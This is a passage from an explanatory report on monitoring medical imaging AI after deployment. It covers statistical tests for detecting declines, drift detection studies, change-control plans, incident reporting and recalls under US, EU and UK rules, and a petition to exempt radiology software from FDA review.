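A disagreement rate can be calculated from all X-rays, but sensitivity can be calculated only from those of patients who have the disease. A breast screening centre that finds 30 cancers a year would need nearly seven years of data in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

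### Looking again every month

These figures assume a single comparison. If the hospital tests each month's results at the 5% level, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. With ten tools, a false alarm is almost certain. Retesting one growing set of cases after each new batch also raises the risk, but more slowly, from 5% for one test to about 19% for ten.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of looks. For 12 looks, each test has a limit of 0.4%, and the number of cases rises from 325 to about 570.

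A sequential test allows the hospital to check the results as often as it likes. Staff start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 8/3 for each disagreement and by 92/97 for each agreement. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at an 8% disagreement rate divided by its probability at a 3% rate. If the true rate is still 3%, the multipliers average exactly 1, so the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate is 8%, the score usually passes 20 after a little over 100 cases. Most of the reduction from 325 cases comes from treating the 3% baseline as known exactly, which is only reasonable after a long run in shadow mode.

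This test is slow to detect a failure if the tool works well for a long time first. After 1,000 cases at 3%, the score is typically so close to zero that the hospital would need more than 800 cases at 8% for it to reach 20.

### Control charts and the CUSUM

A control chart plots a result over time, with limits that mark its normal range. If a hospital checks 100 random X-rays a week and expects three disagreements, the standard deviation is 1.7, and a common upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 8.1. Such a chart quickly reveals a sudden, large rise in disagreements but can miss a modest one for months.

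The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the number of disagreements in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance, usually set about halfway between the acceptable and unacceptable levels. In this invented example, *k* is 5, and the hospital investigates when *S* reaches 5.

| Week | *x*(*t*) | *x*(*t*) − *k* | *S*(*t*) |
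|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | +3 | 6 |

No single week is above 8.1, but the CUSUM gives an alarm in week 7. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long period of good performance beforehand doesn't delay the alarm. With these settings, a tool that stays at 3% causes a false alarm about once in ten years, and a rise to 8% usually triggers an alarm within two or three weeks. A lower alarm level would shorten that delay but cause more false alarms.

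In comments to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) recommends control charts. It would investigate when one result is several standard deviations from the average, or when several consecutive results fall on the same side of the average. It advises looking first for causes outside the model, which it considers far more common. For example, a new scanner may label its images in a way the software doesn't recognise, or temporary staff may use the tool wrongly.

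### Late diagnoses and feedback

A hospital can count disagreements between the tool and clinicians within days, but a disagreement isn't necessarily the tool's error, and establishing the correct diagnosis may take much longer. Interval cancers can appear up to two years after a mammogram, so a chart of missed cancers can lag the tool's current performance by that long. Most patients with a clear result never have a further test to confirm it. The American College of Radiology (2025) notes that hospitals can confirm risk scores only by tracking patients over time, and that radiologists often can't check a tool's measurements without extensive manual work.

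The college calls the final radiology report the primary clinical reference standard. But once radiologists see the tool's output, their reports are no longer an independent check on it. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax and the tool runs in shadow mode, where radiologists don't see its output. The tool flags 88 of the patients and the radiologists report 80. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the tool will have flagged about 70 of the 80 reported cases, so its measured sensitivity will match its true sensitivity of 88%.

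Suppose that after a year of live use the tool's true sensitivity has fallen from 88% to 70%. Of 100 diseased cases, the radiologists report all 70 that the tool flags but only 12 of the other 30, because they have come to rely on it. An audit that measures the tool against their reports would put its sensitivity at 70 / 82 = 85%, a fall of three points instead of 18. Detecting an 18-point fall would take about 80 diseased cases in each period, but detecting a three-point fall would take about 2,000.

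Acting on a tool's output can also distort its measured performance. If doctors successfully treat patients whom the tool predicts will deteriorate, correct warnings look like false alarms. If doctors mostly biopsy patients whom the tool flags, the cancers it misses go unrecorded for longer. A hospital can reduce these problems by recording the radiologist's opinion before showing the output, or by hiding the output for a small random share of cases. Hiding the output is easier to defend when the tool only adds marks to an image, because the affected patients still get the care they would have had without the tool.

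### Comparing new images with old ones

Drift detectors compare recent images or outputs with a baseline, so they don't need diagnoses. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes one change they are meant to catch, in which a tool developed on images from varied settings is used mostly in hospitals with poorer-quality images.

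Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. The first detector uses a neural network to compress each X-ray into 512 numbers, then measures how far apart an older and a newer batch are. To check whether the distance could be due to chance, it shuffles the images between the batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches are at least as far apart. The second detector does the same with the 14 scores that a diagnostic network gives each X-ray. The third uses both the images and the scores.

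COVID-19 provided a natural test because, from March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs became frequent and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The diagnostic network's average AUC hardly changed. The combined detector detected both the start and the end of the first wave, but late. The study design probably caused some of the delay, because each comparison needed 500 images from each period, and these took longer to collect when patient numbers fell.

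The steady AUC doesn't prove that the network handled COVID-19 well. A program had extracted the 14 labels from radiology reports, and COVID-19 was not one of them.

Kore and colleagues also artificially changed the mix of patients in batches of 4,000 images. The combined detector detected the change when the share of patients aged 18 to 35 rose by 5%, but for patients over 65 the rise had to reach 30%. The researchers could not explain this difference. For men the rise had to reach 40%, and with batches of 500 the detector never gave a clear signal. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The AUC stayed fairly stable under most of these changes, while results for individual diseases were more sensitive but very noisy.

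Sudden technical faults are easier to catch. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) shows weekly outputs from a triage tool for a single scanner. The software was updated in week 6, and in week 7 the outputs moved too far from their baseline. Staff paused the tool and fixed an error in how the images were prepared, and results were normal again by week 10.

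### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

A detector can correctly report a change that makes no difference to patients. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two public networks for reading chest X-rays. The last step of each network converts 1,024 internal numbers into a few scores, and many changes to those numbers do not affect the scores. The researchers made only changes of this kind, so every score stayed the same to 13 decimal places. In all six tests, a detector based on the internal numbers raised an alarm and one based on the scores did not.

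The researchers then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, for instance by blurring them or adding noise. The detector based on internal numbers gave an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the one based on scores for 52%. The researchers measured harm as the change in the Brier score, the average squared gap between a tool's probability and the outcome. The size of the shift in the average probability, one of the simplest signals, predicted this harm best. The signals from the internal numbers did no better than a guess based on the average harm in other tests. However, one of them ranked first for predicting a loss of AUC, so the best signal depends on which kind of harm matters.

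These results may not apply to commercial tools. Both networks did not reach the minimum accuracy the researchers had set in advance, and artificial blur only roughly imitates a faulty scanner.

Accuracy can also fall while the images look the same, and no comparison of images will reveal this kind of decline. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that was trained, before there was a vaccine, to predict deaths from COVID-19. It would dangerously overestimate the risk for vaccinated patients, even if their X-rays looked like earlier ones. Similarly, if new guidelines change which nodules count as suspicious, a tool can immediately become less accurate on identical scans.

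Drift detection is still useful for deciding when to repeat an audit, or whom to include in it. Kore and colleagues imagine a triage tool with seven false alarms among 90 men and two among ten women. If the hospital always audits 90 men and ten women, it will keep measuring a false-alarm rate of 9%, even if women come to make up 90% of patients and the true rate rises to about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't match its counts.) If the hospital used a detector that picked up the change in patients, it would know to draw a new sample.

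### Estimating accuracy with few diagnoses or none

If a tool's probabilities are well calibrated, the hospital can use them to estimate its accuracy without anyone checking the images. Suppose the tool flags 300 X-rays as positive, with an average pneumothorax probability of 63%. About 189 of these should show a pneumothorax. If the probabilities for the unflagged X-rays add up to 25, the tool has probably missed about 25 cases, and its estimated sensitivity is 189 / (189 + 25) = 88%.

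Drift can ruin the calibration this method depends on. If a new scanner makes the tool give 30 real pneumothoraxes a probability of 1% each, the calculation counts them as only 0.3 cases. The estimated sensitivity barely changes, although the tool has missed all 30. More elaborate methods train a second model to predict which outputs are wrong. Badea and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind fail when a change affects only the errors or only the signals used to predict them.

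Adding a small number of expert diagnoses makes the estimate of the tool's performance more trustworthy. Dolin and colleagues suggest active labelling, in which experts check the most informative cases, such as those on which the tool is least certain. The hospital then has to allow for how it chose the cases. If the tool flags 300 of 10,000 X-rays, scores 700 just below the threshold and scores 9,000 far below it, a sample drawn mostly from the 700 would not represent all 10,000.

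| Group | X-rays | Checked | Pneumothoraxes found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 50 | 32 | 192 |
| Just below the threshold | 700 | 400 | 12 | 21 |
| Far below the threshold | 9,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The raw sample suggests a sensitivity of 32 / 44 = 73%, which is much too low because experts checked so many borderline cases. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 192 / 213 = 90%. But although experts found no pneumothoraxes in 200 of the 9,000 lowest-scoring X-rays, there could still be up to about 135 among all 9,000, which would reduce the sensitivity to only 55%. Experts would have to check more than 2,000 of these X-rays to rule out more than ten missed cases. Active labelling therefore works well for errors near the threshold but poorly for confident misses, which are often the most dangerous.

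### The proposal to make statistical testing standard

In their 2025 position paper, Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals mostly monitor tools by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be seriously harmed before anyone notices a decline. They propose monitoring tools with formal tests that have stated error rates. A hospital would first test whether its patients, their images or the link between images and diagnoses had changed. If so, it would test whether the tool's performance had declined, then look for the groups most affected.

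They offer two versions of the performance test. One asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ:

*M*(before) − *M*(after) > τ

One test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance, and another checks whether it is below a fixed minimum. With a tolerance of five percentage points and a minimum of 85%, a tool that drops from 95% to 89% fails the first test but passes the second, while a tool that drops from 86% to 84% passes the first but fails the second. Because the tests can give different results, a hospital could sensibly use both.

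Dolin and colleagues also compare their approach with three alternatives. Continually retraining the tool requires a steady supply of diagnoses and means that auditors must assess a product that keeps changing. Bayesian methods for finding when a change occurred need reliable prior estimates, which hospitals rarely have. Conformal methods, which check whether new cases differ unusually from earlier ones, assume that the order of cases doesn't matter, which is often untrue in a hospital.

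The proposal's main strength is requiring a hospital to decide in advance how large a decline it will tolerate and how often it will accept a false alarm. Current guidance from the radiology colleges does not specify these numbers. The main weakness is its reliance on diagnoses, which Dolin and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem. Testing performance only after finding a change is also questionable, because a large hospital will constantly find statistically significant but harmless changes, while a small one may find no change and so never test performance. It would be safer to test performance on a fixed schedule as well. The proposal covers only tools that classify or predict, not the newer ones that draft reports.

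### The FDA's request for comment

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (30 September 2025) invited ideas on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Its six groups of questions covered performance measures, monitoring methods, data sources, triggers for action, the influence of users, and practical barriers. The FDA acknowledged that makers mostly evaluate devices with retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions. It was most interested in methods that hospitals already use at scale. The FDA stated that the request was not guidance and proposed no change in policy.

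According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the makers' trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA opposed new rules, arguing that existing quality-system rules already require makers to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. Newberger (2025) writes in *Request for Comments*, a law blog post, that the FDA would need a change in the law to impose special duties on AI devices. The existing rules give monitoring a legal basis, but complaints rarely reveal disease that a device missed.

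Hospitals objected mainly to the cost. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association supports monitoring in proportion to risk but wants makers to be responsible for it, since some rural hospitals lack the staff. The American College of Radiology considers automation essential because there are too many cases to check by hand. Experts must still review disagreements, since automatic labels can be wrong. The college asked the FDA to count participation in registries such as its own Assess-AI towards makers' surveillance duties. It has a financial interest in this because it charges sites to take part, but small hospitals do need a way to pool their cases.

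The request has not yet led to a binding rule on monitoring. In August, FDA (2026) asked for views on monitoring again in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI, a non-profit organisation that works on healthcare safety. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was looking for hospitals in November to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices over time. He gave no timetable or contract value. He also questioned how much protection human review provides, because requiring a clinician to look at every X-ray doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors.

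ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that the project will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If the 12 months start when recruitment ends, the data will not be complete until spring 2028.

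## Updates, incident reports and recalls

After selling a product, a manufacturer must still by law get permission for changes that could significantly affect safety, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw faulty products. Most of what outsiders know about failures of medical AI comes from the resulting records, which document broken equipment much better than missed diagnoses.

### How a change control plan works

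A US maker that retrains its network normally has to file a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without another submission. According to Ropes & Gray (2024), the FDA released final guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025.

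A plan has three parts. The table applies them to an example from the December 2024 text, software that helps a primary care clinician assess skin lesions. The impact assessment entry is invented.

| Part | What the maker writes | Skin-lesion software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, specific enough to test | Run the software on more phones and tablets, if their cameras meet a stated minimum |
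| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, test methods, pass marks and the way users will hear of the change | Show that accuracy on each new phone is statistically equivalent to the original |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | More clinics can use the software, but some phones may alter colours, so the test includes pale and dark lesions |

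If the software passes the tests on two new smartphones, the maker updates the labelling, tells users and releases the change. Adding a thermographic camera, which records heat, requires a new submission because the plan does not cover it. A version for patients to use themselves also requires one, because the plan does not address the risks of use without a clinician.

A maker also has to follow its own protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software for a patient group named in its plan, but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company then needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change. The rule makes sense for diagnostic tools too, because a more lenient reference standard can make a worse network look better.

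The choice of which earlier version to compare an update with also matters. If each update may be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower a tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80% while passing every test. The FDA therefore asks makers how they will compare a new version with earlier ones, including the original. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan for Fibresolve, which helps diagnose lung fibrosis. The new version had to meet the overall sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, but in subgroups it could be worse than the previous version by up to a set margin. The fixed targets guard against a gradual overall decline, but subgroup results could still decline slightly with each update.

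When a maker later files a new submission, the FDA wants a summary of the changes made under the plan but does not intend to review again whether each change was adequate. The main check on these changes is therefore the maker's own quality system.

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had one, and 15 of those were in radiology. In *PCCPs*, Al-Faruque (2025) reports that Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, saw numbers growing but complained that some companies submit plans for changes that need no permission anyway, while others propose changes too vague to evaluate. A plan covers only the changes a maker makes to its own product, so it would not have prevented the jump in flagged mammograms in Scotland, which followed an upgrade to the X-ray machines.

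### The same update in Europe and Britain

The MDR has no equivalent of the PCCP. A maker must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, and the notified body decides whether it needs to assess them. For the skin-lesion software, the two new phones might or might not count as a substantial change, and the maker cannot settle this permanently when it first applies for certification.

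The AI Act is closer to the American approach. A change the maker planned and documented in the initial assessment is not a "substantial modification", so it does not trigger a new assessment under the Act. These provisions will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and they do not remove the duty to notify under the MDR. Al-Faruque quotes Martin Witte of TÜV SÜD, which has a notified body, as saying he had taken part in European Commission discussions about adding plans for such changes to the device regulations.

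Britain's 2002 regulations also require makers to tell their approved body about substantial changes, and do not provide for a change plan agreed in advance. For a CE-marked product sold in Britain, the EU notified body decides on such changes. Clinics in different countries may therefore use different versions of a product with the same name, and a hospital cannot assume that an American study tested the version it has bought.

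### What makers must report

The FDA requires makers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. A malfunction must be reported if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

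| | United States | European Union (MDR) | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either | An incident that led or might have led to death or serious harm | The same, with wrong diagnostic results named explicitly |
| Usual deadline for the maker | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 5 working days if urgent action is needed | 10 days for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | 10 days for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat |
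| Regular safety report | Not for most 510(k) devices | Every year for class IIb, every two years for IIa | Every year for class IIb, every two years for IIa |

Manufacturers in Europe must also send customers a field safety notice when they correct or withdraw a product to prevent serious harm. National regulators publish these notices, but Europe's central database is unfinished. Its module for incident reports was not yet running in May 2025, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026).

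From August 2028, Article 72 of the AI Act will require makers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a product's life, under a written plan that they can combine with their MDR plan. Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents, but because the MDR already deals with harm to health, makers of medical devices will only have to report breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For example, a maker would report a missed cancer under the MDR alone, but might also have to report under the AI Act if its tool worked much worse for one ethnic group.

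Great Britain strengthened its rules with *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*. Ministers made the regulations on 16 December 2024 (UK Parliament, 2024), and the regulations came into force six months later, on 16 June 2025. They cover devices that makers put on the market or into service from that date.

The British definition of an incident includes a wrong result from a diagnostic device if the result informs a treatment decision. The MDR's definition covers malfunctions, declines in performance, use errors caused by a device's design, inadequate information from the maker and undesirable side-effects. It does not name wrong diagnostic results, so a maker could more easily argue that an occasional miss is normal. British makers must choose in advance a statistical method for spotting a significant rise in incidents.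 For laboratory tests, which include software that reads tissue slides, they must look separately for a rise in wrong results compared with the stated performance. Errors in software that reads X-rays can do just as much harm, but its makers have no such duty.

In Britain, makers' regular safety reports must estimate how many people use a device and how often. These figures are needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Makers send the reports to the approved body, but the regulations do not require them to publish the figures.

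### What the American reports contain

The FDA publishes adverse-event reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 63% of the reports, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter that works with a phone, and neither analyses medical images. The main product code for radiology triage software had two reports.

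Such small numbers cannot show that triage software is safe, and the 594 reports on the other two products do not show that they are dangerous. A company that reports diligently will look worse than one that does not, and some of the glucose meter reports describe users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. The database recorded two deaths, both of meter users, but neither family's account linked the death to the device.

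The reports are also incomplete. None includes the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps because some users never reply to their questions.

### A false negative from 2019

One case in the database involves HeartFlow, a service that uses CT scans to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. On 18 January 2019, a HeartFlow analysis of a hospital patient was negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another CT scan showed that the first result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, which involves passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries.

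HeartFlow investigated and concluded that one of its analysts had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly. The database lists the event as an injury, which Babic and colleagues consider inaccurate because the device did not cause the harm. Their view seems too narrow. They say themselves that the US rules count user error as a possible factor in a reportable event. The patient received a wrong result from a service that combines software with human work, and a hospital deciding whether to trust the service needs to know about errors in both.

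The case came to light because the patient soon had symptoms and a second scan that contradicted the first. It also depended on the company's own investigation. Babic and colleagues suggest that someone independent should investigate serious injuries and deaths before the report is filed, which would make the stated cause more believable but could delay filing.

### Why missed diagnoses go unreported

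In the invented pneumothorax audit, the tool missed 40 of 230 cases in three months, or about 160 a year at one hospital. That equals a sixth of the number of reports Babic and colleagues found for 823 devices over 14 years. Few of the 160 would reach a regulator. Radiologists caught 25 of the 40, so those patients came to no harm. In the other 15, the radiologist also missed the pneumothorax, and anyone who reviewed the case would probably blame human error. If the maker had stated a sensitivity of 83%, the tool was also working as described, so it is hard to call any single miss a malfunction.

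Babic and colleagues make a similar point about probabilities. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool has not necessarily made an error. Poor calibration can be detected only across many patients, so a system that collects reports one patient at a time will miss it. It will also miss tools that are merely useless, because doctors tend to ignore them without complaining.

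Harm can take years to appear. A patient whose lung nodule goes unmarked may have no symptoms until long after the hospital has replaced the software. An investigator would then need to know which version read the X-ray, at what threshold, and what the image looked like after processing. The FDA's standard form has fields for details such as model, serial and lot numbers, which suit a pump or a scanner. It has no separate fields for the version of the network, the threshold or the input image, so this information reaches the database only if the person reporting adds it.

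Even reports that exist can be hard to find. Most regulators' databases do not mark devices as AI, and Ong and colleagues found that the same product may have different names in different countries. The team screened reports by hand because automatic text analysis was not accurate enough.

In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA asks makers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. Makers are only asked to consider this question, and most devices have no change control plan.

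### How often AI devices are recalled

The FDA's definition of a recall covers corrections as well as removals from the market, so a software recall may mean installing a new version. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's figures. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat lower rate, with 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) recalled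 by August 2024.

Lee and colleagues report that 43.4% of recalls took place within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Some devices were recalled more than once, so the study's estimates by device are more useful. It estimates that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk was therefore highest in the first year, when hospitals have the least experience with a product.

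The causes of recalls are harder to establish. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the root causes listed for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42%, compared with 7% of recalls across all 510(k) devices, and makers were still investigating another 23%. "Software design" could mean a badly trained network or a display that mixes up left and right.

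Use error was the root cause of only two of the 162 recalls. Ren and colleagues recorded whether anyone had ever reported a use problem with a device, and found such reports for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. They write that use-related problems most often triggered recalls, but their data do not show this, because a reported problem need not have been the reason for the recall.

Ren and colleagues also looked for warning signs in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so a hospital that had checked both would have had no warning about those 22. The search may have missed some reports because it relied on the names of products and makers.

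### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Both studies found more recalls among devices without reported clinical testing. Lee and colleagues estimated that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) of devices with it. The table gives the unadjusted figures from Ren and colleagues, who used Windecker and colleagues' sample.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
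|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Documents say there was no study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The last two rows suggest that devices without a clinical study may be recalled more often because of the kinds of product they are, rather than because they were not tested. For example, a CT scanner that uses AI to sharpen its images may need no clinical study of accuracy, and its maker may recall it for a faulty motor. If many of the devices without a study are products like this, they will raise the group's recall rate even if testing makes no difference.

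Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study (range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The estimated risk was therefore about a third higher without a study, compared with the threefold difference in the table, though both estimates were very uncertain. Devices with no information about a study were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Ren and colleagues still describe this as an increased likelihood because they treat an 80% probability of a higher risk as sufficient evidence.

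The model may also have underestimated the effect of poor testing on recalls, because it adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to such problems, and these lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of that effect from the estimate.

Lee and colleagues adjusted for year of clearance, specialty and company type, but not for hardware. Hardware could also help explain why public companies had nearly six times the odds of a recall, since large public companies make many of the scanners. These companies may also have bigger departments for finding and reporting faults. The study left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so a company that fixes a fault in its next version without calling it a recall has a cleaner record than one that announces it.

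The recall studies are therefore a reason to watch untested products closely in their first year, but they are weak evidence that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. A stronger analysis would compare standalone diagnostic products of the same type, with and without a clinical study, and count only recalls for wrong results. The whole sample includes 14 recalls of standalone software, which is too few for this analysis yet.

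### Proposals for better records

Babic and colleagues want makers to tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in their training data or conditions of use, and to report performance for different groups of patients. These reports would reveal failures that no single case can show. However, a maker often does not know that a hospital has bought a new scanner or started to treat older patients, and it cannot calculate accuracy without the hospital's diagnoses. The reporting requirement would work only if hospitals also had to supply data.

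Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the maker provides confirmatory evidence. An advantage is that missing evidence would then count against the maker. But someone would have to decide what happens to hospitals that depend on a product when its clearance lapses, and small companies might struggle to pay for the studies.

Ong and colleagues propose that regulators first improve their databases by labelling AI products as such, using standard identifiers that link each report to a version, and publishing a minimum set of facts about every authorised device. Later, regulators could search one another's databases without handing over confidential records. The later stages would need money and cooperation that regulators may not have. Adding a version number and an AI label to existing forms would cost less, and would let investigators check whether reports about a product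 increased after an update.

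## How the frameworks compare when applied to real products

No independent study seems to have followed the same products through several regulators. The best substitute is the public record of a dispute between the FDA and Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software detects disease on chest X-rays and CT scans. Harrison.ai sells in more than 40 countries and supplies over 40 NHS trusts, but it offers much less in the United States than elsewhere. In the dispute, both sides had to explain what American review adds.

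### The same software in different markets

Radiologists in Sydney, London and Hong Kong can use tools that look for hundreds of findings on chest X-rays and other scans, according to Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026). In the US, the company's nine clearances cover 13 indications on chest X-rays and brain CT. One reason for the difference is that the FDA clears detection software only for the findings its maker has tested, whereas a European notified body can certify a product with a long list of findings in one assessment.

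Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reproduces a 2024 slide by the radiologist Keith Dreyer that shows the same gap between the United States and other markets. But the gap is in the number of findings, and a longer list helps patients only if the software detects the extra findings well. If a program looks for 100 findings with a specificity of 99% for each, and its errors are independent, it will put at least one false mark on 63% of healthy X-rays. Testing each finding separately would not make this obvious.

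The table shows how each system would treat three kinds of product.

| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray software with many findings | Clearance for the findings tested | One certificate can cover them all | Accepts the CE mark until June 2030 |
| Vara's software, which reports normal mammograms alone | Does not fit the triage rule, which keeps every scan in the queue | Certified in September 2026 | Accepts the CE mark until June 2030 |
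| PANProfiler Colorectal, which reads slides of bowel cancer | FDA review before sale | Normally class C, so a notified body checks it | A general laboratory test, which the maker certifies itself |

No market is the strictest for every product. Britain's treatment of PANProfiler is the most surprising, because misreading a cancer slide can do as much harm as misreading a mammogram.

Review times are hard to compare for a similar reason. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time on hold. The new European limits add up to 260 days if the steps run in sequence, not counting time the manufacturer takes. A single American review should therefore be quicker, but a company seeking clearance for many findings may need several reviews. Harrison.ai received its first clearance in 2022 and was still adding findings in 2026.

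The company estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and it blames regulation. Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, which gives hospitals plenty to choose from. The American College of Radiology (2026) points out that practices get no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring these tools, which may deter them just as much.

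### What Harrison.ai proposed

In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. Congress allows such exemptions for class II devices if the FDA finds that review is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. If the FDA does not respond to a petition within 180 days, the law treats the petition as granted (Federal Register, 2025), so the agency had until about 20 April 2026 to refuse this one.

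The petition covered software for detection, diagnosis, combined detection and diagnosis, and triage. These products account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices, according to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. A maker could have skipped the 510(k) for a new product on these conditions:

- It already had a clearance. A triage clearance would have counted only for new triage products, but a clearance for any of the other three types would have counted for all three.
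- It had a post-market plan that included performance monitoring.
- Hospitals could export the software's results, and users could open the instructions from within the program.
- It sold only to sites that trained their staff on the device and whose main users could interpret the images without it.

The existing special controls would have stayed in force, so the maker would still have had to test the software and show that readers did better with it. But nobody outside the company would have examined the tests before the software went on sale. As the notice was worded, a company with one clearance for finding tooth decay on dental X-rays could have launched software that estimates whether a breast lesion is cancer.

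Harrison.ai also wanted more freedom in choosing test methods, such as a study that tests many findings together, as a radiologist would look for them. Separate reader studies for 100 findings would take about 33,000 hours of radiologists' time, at about 330 hours per study. One study can cover several findings, because an X-ray often shows more than one abnormality, but rare findings would still need a large collection of cases.

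### Supporters and opponents

The FDA received 48 comments, most of them against the petition. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket* quotes both sides. Lunit, which makes imaging software, argued that when experienced companies repeat the 510(k) for every minor update or new type of lesion, it adds a lot of cost and delay but little safety. Quibim, another maker, supported the petition on the condition that transparency and training be mandatory. It said the current rules push companies to seek narrow clearances for single findings, while hospitals abroad can buy integrated systems.

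Not all makers supported the petition. RevealDx, which had received its own clearance in February, asked the FDA to reject it entirely because nobody had yet established that post-market surveillance works well for these products. CHAI, the coalition behind the model card, said the existing system filters out poor algorithms. The Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging pointed out that patients and their families usually suffer the consequences of a missed or delayed diagnosis.

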